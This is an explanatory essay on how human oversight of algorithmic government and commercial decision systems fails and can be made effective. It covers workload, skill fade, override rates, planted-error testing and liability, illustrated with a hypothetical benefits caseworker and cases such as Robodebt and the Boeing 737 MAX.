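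The order in which she sees the facts also matters. People tend to hold on to the first piece of information they get, so a caseworker who first reads "potential fraudster" may interpret the payslips in that light. If the screen showed her the payslips first, she would at least form her own impression before seeing the flag.

### What sufficient time costs

Time is the easiest of the four to measure and costs the most to provide. The Dutch authority doesn't propose a minimum, and an example from the EDPS shows why. A reviewer can confirm in a moment that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether that person is committing an offence.

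Suppose that 320 of the 400 files the agency's system flags each day are simple and take three minutes each to review, while the other 80 are difficult and take 25. The simple files then take 16 hours a day and the difficult ones a little over 33, for a total of about 49. If a caseworker can review files attentively for seven hours a day, the agency needs about seven caseworkers. It now has one, and it may have bought the system to avoid paying the salaries of the others.

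The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. An agency that adopts these measures may find that its system saves much less money than the vendor promised. This is a reason to calculate the cost of review before buying the system, because afterwards the only easy way to save money is to spend less time on each file.

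### Skills that fade

A caseworker who was competent when hired can be incompetent five years later because of skill fade, the gradual loss of an ability that a person no longer uses. Investigating a claim involves noticing what is odd, thinking of several explanations, and knowing which document to check to tell them apart. When the system flags what is odd and proposes the explanation, the caseworker practises only the last step, and may skip even that under time pressure.

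Managers will find it hard to notice when a caseworker's own judgement weakens. She will probably agree with the system more often and finish cases sooner, so her performance figures may improve. The weakness shows when the system fails and she has to work without it.

The EDPS cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as a warning. The pilots had come to rely on automated systems they did not understand well enough, so they were poorly prepared to fly the aircraft by hand when the systems failed. Staff in a benefits office face fewer emergencies than pilots, but they have no equivalent of a flight simulator in which to practise for them.

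New staff pose a different problem because they never acquired the skill in the first place. An agency that has used its system for ten years may have nobody under forty who has investigated a claim from the beginning. Training can't easily replace that experience, since the people who could teach it have also stopped practising.

The usual remedy is to have staff keep deciding some cases without the system. The EDPS recommends periodically testing how they decide without it and rotating them between tasks, and the Dutch draft suggests regularly giving reviewers cases to decide alone. If one file in ten reached the caseworker without a flag or a summary, she would get about 40 such files a day at her present workload, far too many to investigate properly. Two or three a day, with enough time for each, would be better. The EDPS also recommends reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the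 system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

### Authority on paper and at the desk

To have authority over an algorithm, a human reviewer first needs the formal power to override it. In 2020, after the pandemic had disrupted the school year, Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group reviewed the grades but had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so its members' expertise could protect students only if Ofqual chose to act on their advice.

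The EDPS advises organisations to write the power to override into the job description and to give staff a formal way to halt the entire system when they suspect a general fault. If the tax office changes its file format and the system starts producing wrong flags, the benefits caseworker may be free to refuse each one, but she also needs either the power to stop the run or a supervisor who will answer her call.

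The human also needs a practical way to use her authority. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, a manager gets an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown him how to change the entry. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and pilots who had received too little information and training struggled to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

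In an office, the obstacle may be merely tedious. Suppose the caseworker refuses a flag because the tax record is wrong, but she can't correct the record. The system compares the same data that night and flags the claimant again in the morning. She will have to refuse the flag every day until someone fixes the record or until she or a colleague covering for her accepts it.

### Targets, penalties and the employer's wishes

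People with the power and the means to override a system may still have good reasons not to. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it", according to research that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

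Recording when a human changes an algorithm's output is generally good practice, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends it. But advisers in Poland had to explain their decisions only when they disagreed with the algorithm, which made agreeing the safe choice. Checking a random selection of both agreements and disagreements would remove much of this incentive to agree.

Targets can have the same effect without any threat. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because management set targets for the number of notices and gave less weight to whether they were correct. An employee who protected claimants by investigating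 every doubtful case would have missed her target.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, has tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. About 1,400 people took part in experiments on hiring and lending decisions. One group decided without recommendations, while others received them from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The researchers then held interviews and workshops to learn how people had reached their decisions.

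The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. If people follow both systems equally, their oversight does little to correct the unfair one, and the outcome for applicants depends mainly on which system the employer bought. Participants also tended to put the company's interests before fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or left participants to guess them.

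This finding suggests that training would not be enough. It might help people recognise a biased recommendation, but it would not make them act against what they believe their employer wants. An experiment can't fully reproduce a workplace, but an employer's interests probably have more influence in a real one, where the employer pays salaries and decides on promotions.

The Platform Work Directive's ban on dismissal protects a reviewer whose manager punishes her for overriding the software, but not one who never overrides it because she wants to meet a target or please the company. Legislators could address the second case by forbidding targets that reward approvals, but the EU's rules for overseers don't expressly do so.

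### Four conditions, applied to the caseworker

Sarah Sterz and colleagues brought these requirements together in 2024 in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, on which the EDPS builds its advice. They argue that for oversight to reduce risks, the overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Epistemic access means being in a position to know those facts. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or distraction can prevent.

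The caseworker with 400 files a day does unevenly on the four.

| Condition | What she has | What she lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can refuse any suspension | She can't correct the data or stop the system |
| Epistemic access | Experience, a summary and the full file if she opens it | Time to open most files; the claimant's side of the story |
| Self-control | She is calm and alert at nine in the morning | A workload that lets her stay so until five |
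| Fitting intentions | She wants to treat claimants fairly | A manager who wants the same and doesn't count refusals against her |

The agency could describe her as competent and authorised on paper, and the middle column would support that. Almost everything in the right-hand column is something only the agency can supply. Another course would slightly improve her epistemic access and leave the rest unchanged.

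The EDPS instead calls the third condition "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override a decision when appropriate. This definition is close to causal power and doesn't cover fatigue. The original term seems more useful for people who do repetitive work, because a caseworker can have all the power she needs but be too tired to use it.

Of these four conditions, Article 26(2) of the AI Act leaves out intentions. Competence and training correspond roughly to epistemic access, and authority to causal power, while support could cover whatever helps a person stay attentive. The omission is understandable, since an employer can't certify what its staff want, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that oversight of discriminatory systems may fail because of the overseers' intentions. The law could address intentions indirectly by regulating the incentives that shape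 them.

The four conditions may not all be strictly necessary in every case. Even an indifferent clerk will stop a suspension if the file shows that the claimant is three years old. The conditions make more sense as requirements for oversight that an agency can rely on, including for errors that take effort to find.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

Counting human reviewers is much easier than finding out whether their review has any effect. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority examined how the country's tax administration selects returns and taxpayers for closer attention. The administration used more than 100 selection tools, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and for a few it didn't know. The authority told the administration to assess whether the intervention was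 meaningful and requested a plan by December 2025 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, 2025).

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, is the obvious place to start. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers approved the recommendations without scrutiny or that the recommendations were usually right.

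An override rate provides little information. In each of three imaginary offices, for example, caseworkers refuse 20 of 1,000 flags, a rate of 2%.

| Office | Wrong flags | Wrong flags refused | Right flags refused | People wrongly suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good system, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B: bad system, passive reviewers | 400 | 20 | 0 | 380 |
| C: good system, reviewers who refuse at random | 20 | 0 or 1 | 19 or 20 | 19 or 20 |

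The override rate does not distinguish the best office from the other two. A manager who demanded more overrides would make office A worse, because every flag the office now accepts is correct.

The rate becomes informative once the agency knows how often the system is wrong. If a share *p* of flags is wrong and the caseworkers refuse a share *r* of all flags, they can't have caught more than *r* ÷ *p* of the errors, even if every refusal was correct. In office B, that limit is 2% ÷ 40%, or one error in twenty. If VioGén's recommendations were wrong in 20% of cases, officers who departed from 5% of them could have corrected at most a quarter of the errors. Because this is only an upper limit, the agency can use it to show that reviewers are failing, but not that they are succeeding.

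To know *p*, the agency has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of flags, including ones the caseworkers approved. The EDPS checklist likewise calls for samples that include different types of outcome, and gives 10% of decisions as an example.

A high override rate is also a concern. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm has design flaws, and an organisation should deal with the risks before putting it into production. If caseworkers had to refuse 40% of flags, a better system would help the agency more than better caseworkers would.

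### Planting errors

An agency can also use the deliberate errors that might keep a monitor alert to measure a reviewer's performance, by counting how many she catches. The Dutch draft compares this to mystery shopping. Airports already do it with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The feedback may be as valuable as the measurement, because a benefits caseworker seldom learns whether a flag she approved was right.

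If the agency plants 40 wrong flags among a caseworker's files over a month and she refuses 12, her measured detection rate is 30%. With so few planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. With ten planted errors and three caught, the range would be roughly 11% to 60%, which is too wide to support any conclusion about her.

The result can also be used to estimate how many errors she misses in real cases. If she refused 150 real flags in the same period and a thorough check confirms that 120 of them were wrong, those 120 are about 30% of all the wrong flags she saw. She therefore saw about 400 wrong flags and approved about 280 of them.

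This only works if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A misplaced comma is easy to plant and find, but a late payment that looks like undeclared salary is harder, because the caseworker would have to ask the claimant about it, and an invented claimant can't answer. The agency could solve this by disguising old cases in which it later learned the truth, and letting the caseworker request the documents that the real claimant eventually sent.

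The agency must also include flags that it knows to be right. Otherwise, a caseworker who rejected every flag would catch every planted error and score perfectly, while letting every fraud through. The Dutch authority's draft also suggests mixing in people whom the algorithm did not select. A caseworker who knows that some of her files are there by chance has less reason to assume that each one is suspicious.

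### Time per case, and decisions without the system

Time stamps are easy to collect, and the EDPS checklist includes measuring average reaction times. But the average alone can mislead, because a caseworker who studies her twenty most doubtful files and hurries through the rest can have the same average as one who spends 72 seconds on every file. The agency should also look at the whole distribution of times and at which files each caseworker opened, since someone who approves 300 files without opening any has not reviewed them, whatever her average time.

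The time a reviewer spends on each file is most informative when the agency also plants errors in some files and records which ones she misses. A short time does not prove carelessness, and a long time is even weaker evidence of care, because a file can stay open while she is at lunch. If she misses most of the planted errors in files she closed within a minute but few in files she studied for longer, the agency has a good argument for reducing her workload. If she misses them equally often in both, she probably lacks knowledge or information, and more time would not help much.

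The agency can also have caseworkers decide some cases before they see the flag, which the Dutch draft calls "cognitive forcing". Suppose caseworkers clear 60% of innocent claimants when they judge the files before seeing the flag, but only 30% when they judge similar files after seeing it. The flag is then halving the share of innocent claimants they recognise. If they clear 30% either way, automation bias is not the main problem, and the agency should look at their training or at what the files contain.

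All these tests can frighten the people who take them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring reviewers may make them less willing to question an algorithm openly, which would defeat the purpose of the monitoring. It also wants organisations to authorise reviewers to go against the algorithm and not punish them for mistakes, but still check the quality of their work. The agency could therefore tell caseworkers that it plants errors, use the first results to examine workload and screens, and act against a caseworker only if she does much worse than colleagues under the same conditions.

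The agency should also decide beforehand what result would be good enough. ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit guidance, recommends that organisations write a test plan with the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. If the target is to catch 70% of planted errors and caseworkers catch 30%, the agency has to change the conditions they work in or stop presenting their review as a safeguard. Without a target, it could describe the same 30% as a success.

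## Who answers when human oversight fails

If the benefits caseworker catches 30% of 400 wrong flags, 280 claimants lose money they should have received. The agency's records list her name beside each suspension, but not who set the score above which the system flags a claim, who decided that one person could clear 400 files a day, or who signed the software contract. Anyone who investigates from these records will reach the caseworker first and may look no further.

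### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system is involved in an accident, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even after having little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. Crootof and colleagues think "legal crumple zone" would fit equally well, because the operator may face legal liability as well as blame.

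Ben Wagner (2019) explains in *Liable, but Not in Control?* that the law contributes to this because most rules address either human or machine decisions, and few address the two acting together. He discusses self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and content moderation on social media, where a person may do little more than approve what software has selected. Rules on automated decisions then don't apply because a human took part, while rules on human decisions presuppose control that that person may not have. The benefits agency could exploit both gaps by telling the data protection authority that the caseworker makes the decisions, and later telling a claimant whose benefits were wrongly suspended that the caseworker made a mistake.

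A caseworker who had the payslip in front of her and plenty of time, and still approved the flag, deserves criticism. A fair test is whether most competent colleagues would have done the same under the same conditions. If they would have, disciplining her won't prevent the next error, because her replacement will have the same screen and target.

### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing initially blamed the pilots. Crootof and colleagues use the case to show how much that explanation left out.

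Investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. They also found that Boeing had knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, and as a result pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. Boeing had not designed an effective way for MCAS and the pilots to exchange information either. The crews therefore had minutes to work out what was wrong with a system they knew little about.

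A more skilful crew might have saved either aircraft, but an airline can't staff every flight with exceptional pilots. Pilots who reacted faster would still have been flying with a flawed system, and fixing the software alone would not have stopped a manufacturer from withholding information from its regulator.

Boeing did eventually have to answer, but only after hundreds of deaths and years of official investigation. A congressional inquiry faulted both the company and the regulator, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud. Congress will not investigate one family's missing rent money, so for smaller harms much depends on whom the law makes responsible in advance.

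### What liability rules reward

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from software is more likely to be liable than the software's developer, although Crootof and colleagues describe American law on this as uncertain. The developer therefore has a reason to sell the software as advice and leave the final decision to a doctor, whether or not the doctor can detect its errors. IDx-DR is one of the few products that make a diagnosis without a human, so its developer carries malpractice insurance.

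Involving a human can also protect a decision from procedural challenge. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that using a secret algorithm to evaluate their work violated due process. Their case would probably have been harder to win if a head teacher had considered the scores and made the decisions herself.

Other rules encourage organisations to take people out of the loop. If the law demands a standard of care that only an algorithm can meet, an organisation takes a legal risk whenever it lets a human intervene. A duty to get the best result for clients can have the same effect where software performs better than people. Immunity from liability also reduces the legal risk of automation. American law, for example, generally protects platforms that take down lawful posts. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube removed over 6.1 million videos, about 5.7 million of them through automated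 flagging.

The incentives also affect how much a vendor spends on safety. Suppose a redesign would cost $2 million and prevent ten injuries that each cost the victim $500,000. A vendor that must pay for all ten injuries saves a net $3 million by redesigning. If it can blame the operator for nine of them, the redesign saves it only $500,000 in damages, for a net loss of $1.5 million.

### Liability for the people outside the loop

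According to Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, American law often lets vendors shift the cost of accidents to buyers. A factory that buys software for its robots may have to promise to cover any claims that arise because its staff didn't follow the manual. If the manual tells a worker to supervise the robot and intervene, almost any accident will look like the worker's failure. Courts rarely strike down such limits on liability. An injured person who sues anyway may struggle to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system, that a safer design was available, or even that software counts as a "product".

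Tesla is Tschider's main example. Its manual tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at all times, and it repeats much of this for a feature called "Full Self-Driving". In such cases, Tschider writes, "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". When people sued over crashes, Tesla argued that the drivers had caused them, and by late 2023 it had defeated most of the lawsuits.

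This defence has since become less dependable. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable for about $243 million over a fatal crash in 2019 that happened while the driver was reaching for his phone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla. A court can hold both the driver and the carmaker responsible if the driver's carelessness and the car's design each contributed to a death.

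Tschider wants courts to stop enforcing contracts that transfer liability for AI to an individual, while allowing some transfers between businesses. She also proposes a federal statute with different duties for different groups.

| Who | What the statute would require |
|---|---|
| Developers | Design, train and test the system for its expected uses; keep design documents for at least ten years |
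| Businesses that license AI | Assess its risks before using it, or accept all of them |
| Individual users | No liability for mere negligence; they would still answer for reckless or intentional conduct |

Under the statute, developers would have to assess risk and design safety measures as if no human were supervising the system. A developer could rely on a human supervisor only after showing that it had designed the system comprehensively for that person's use. For the benefits software, the vendor would have to report that 40% of its flags are wrong. It could cite the 33% that remain wrong after review only after showing that caseworkers could make those corrections under normal working conditions.

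This presumption seems the best part of the proposal, because it allows human oversight but makes the party that relies on it prove that it can work. The rest would be expensive. Tschider acknowledges that her approach could appear heavy-handed and may not be politically possible. She rejects compulsory certification because it would burden small companies most. But she is wary of exempting them from the statute, since a start-up may no longer exist when its product injures someone. She also expects the new federal agency she proposes to lack the staff for routine audits.

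The EU has adopted similar rules for some kinds of damage in its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software as a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, and a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes that person. If a defective diagnostic program injures a patient, the manufacturer therefore can't lower her compensation by arguing that the doctor should have caught the error. But the directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so a claimant who loses only a month's benefits would still have to seek compensation from the agency.

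### Forty-one policies

Green's 2022 study examined 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are policy guidance, and ten concern disputed American risk tools used in criminal justice and in Allegheny County's child welfare service. Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news reports, so they cover a wide range but aren't a random sample. He sorted them by what the human is expected to do.

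| Approach | Documents | Examples | His main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The GDPR; laws in Kenya and Brazil | An organisation can escape the rules by adding a nominal human |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive; the guidance for COMPAS | People often use their discretion to make decisions worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition; British data protection guidance | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

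Green first objects that people can't do what these policies ask of them. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Policies that ask for "meaningful" oversight tend to assume that people will catch errors if they understand the algorithm, but in one study transparency made people worse at detecting a model's mistakes.

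This evidence shows that oversight is unreliable, but not that it is always useless. Green himself mentions the Allegheny County workers who overrode many wrong scores. In the later trial in Dane County, the judge generally did better than the tool would have alone. These exceptions fit Green's practical conclusion that an agency should have to show that oversight works in its own setting before relying on it.

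### How oversight makes bad systems acceptable

The second objection is that oversight policies make people comfortable with systems they should reject. If an algorithm makes too many errors for a legislature to let it decide alone, adding a reviewer who can't find those errors gives the legislature no reason to allow it. Green wants the agency to improve the algorithm or stop using it.

That argument is weaker if the reviewer catches some errors, because a system could then be too poor to run alone but good enough with her help. Green also argues that even a perfect reviewer couldn't make it right to use an accurate system for a purpose that violates people's rights, such as mass surveillance. By removing the mistakes, she would make the system harder to oppose.

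Oversight also lets officials describe the same system in two ways. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics pointed to its limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Leaders can then credit the algorithm for successes and blame the staff for failures.

Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the first known case of its kind in the United States. The three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police used it almost exclusively on Black suspects.

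The investigation was poor, but a much better one might not have been enough. Suppose detectives check 1,000 matches, of which 960 are wrong, and correctly judge 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. They would accept 36 right matches and 96 wrong ones, so almost three-quarters of the accepted matches would point to the wrong person. The department's leaders, not its detectives, had chosen to use such a system. Green wouldn't excuse operators altogether, but he would judge them by what anyone could reasonably have expected of them.

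### Justify first, then ask the public

Green proposes that an agency must justify each high-stakes system before using it, replacing the general rule that a human makes an algorithm acceptable. The agency must first write a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Green argues that some uses should be forbidden outright, and suggests police facial recognition as one. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, is open to inspection, and is reliable enough for the stakes.

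| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Caseworkers need little discretion to compare two income records but a good deal to decide whether to stop a family's payments. The benefits system would probably fall in the top right-hand cell, since 40% of its flags are wrong, and caseworkers would have to work without it.

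If people and the algorithm are to work together, the report must also contain evidence that they can. Green suggests starting with quick experiments on members of the public, to find obvious problems, and then testing the staff who will use the algorithm. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggest that it improves decisions and that staff can oversee it. The report must include a plan for monitoring the algorithm in use, such as by checking whether staff override it more often for one racial group.

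Testing the flags need not take much staff time. Suppose caseworkers decide 80% of files correctly without flags, and the agency wants to know whether flags raise this to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 900 files in each group. At ten minutes a file, this takes about 300 hours, or two months of one caseworker's time. A real test would need more files, because decisions by the same caseworker tend to resemble each other. The agency might have more trouble finding 1,800 old cases for which it knows the right answer.

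In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether the agency may go ahead. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology's purpose, effects and governance, which the council discusses at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the existing procedure under which they publish proposed rules, take public comments and respond to them.

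Public approval may not protect benefit claimants in welfare cases, because they are a minority and voters may well support a harsh fraud system that will never examine their own income. A council could approve the system knowing that it is often wrong. The ban on some uses and the evidence from the first stage would limit this danger, but claimants would be safer if they also had a formal role in the review.

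### Binding the organisation

Crootof and colleagues focus on how people and machines work together once an agency adopts a system, rather than on whether it may adopt one. To avoid the MABA-MABA trap of adding a human to the loop for her supposed strengths, they want regulators to borrow from industries that treat the human and the machine as one system. The nuclear industry came to see its risks this way after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The operators had mistakenly uncovered the reactor core, but their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument measured whether water covered the core.

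In Tschider's summary of the comparison, American rules for railways, nuclear plants and medical devices use some combination of training requirements, licensing and guidance. Reactor operators, for example, need a personal licence and must requalify regularly. Licensing every caseworker in the same way would be excessive, since a country has far more benefits offices than reactors and an error in a benefits office does less damage. But an agency could easily copy other practices, such as testing the software's screens with real caseworkers and investigating serious errors without assuming that the last person to click caused them.

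Johann Laux, who also helped to develop the distinction between constitutive and corrective roles, borrows from democratic government instead. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he assumes that some overseers will probably be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies guard against such office-holders by limiting terms, requiring reasons and letting courts review decisions. Laux proposes six principles that apply the same distrust to AI oversight, including justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions and accountability.

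At the benefits agency, two caseworkers might decide difficult cases together, and caseworkers would rotate off checking flags after a year or two at most. Rotation would make bad habits less likely to settle in, but it would remove a caseworker just as she became good at recognising late wages. Laux's approach therefore suits agencies with enough experienced staff to share the work, and many agencies don't have enough.

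Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert rely more on existing duties. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (2023), they treat human involvement as part of an organisation's own accountability. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides how to use personal data is responsible for following the rules and must be able to prove that it has. On this view, the agency must justify and document the caseworker's role, and it can't transfer its responsibility to her. This approach needs no new institution, but much depends on whether the data protection authority asks for the proof.

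### What governments have tried

The EU's AI Act contains part of what Green wanted. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private companies must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe their human oversight measures and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must also notify a regulator of the results. But an agency can describe its oversight without testing it, and it doesn't need anyone's approval. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules that include this duty, so agencies don't have to comply yet.

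Amsterdam came closer to the full proposal when it developed an algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation. As MIT Technology Review reported in 2025, the city tested the model for bias and consulted a council that represents benefit recipients, which opposed the model. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications, found it was biased in new ways and no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and abandoned it.

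Amsterdam got no working system for the money it spent on the model, but it discovered the model's problems during a limited trial. Michigan, by contrast, ran its unemployment system for almost two years and falsely accused about 20,000 people. Amsterdam's leaders were also willing to accept an unwelcome result. An agency that has already promised savings to its finance ministry may be tempted to keep testing until it gets a better one.

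### Someone who can reopen the case

A good approval process doesn't return money to a claimant whom the system has wronged. Even if only 1% of the agency's flags were wrong, ten of every thousand people flagged would need someone to look into their record and correct it, as Catherine Taylor did after an incorrect background check.

Green allows for this. He doesn't want agencies simply to remove human oversight, and he accepts Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. His proposal would stop an agency from using the reviewer as an excuse for a system it should never have adopted. He says less about what the claimant can demand when an approved system gets her case wrong.

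The person who corrects an error doesn't also have to take the blame for it. The law could require the agency to compensate the claimant regardless of who approved the decision, and reserve discipline for caseworkers who were reckless or dishonest. The agency would then lose money when its reviewers had too little time to find errors, and a caseworker could admit a mistake without risking her job. Compensation might make the agency slower to concede that it was wrong, so an independent body would have to hear disputed cases.

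Individual cases can also reveal faults in the system. If ten claimants show in the same week that the tax office recorded late wages as new income, the reviewer can restore those ten payments, but the agency should search for everyone else with the same error. If only one in four affected people objects, about thirty others have lost their payments without objecting.
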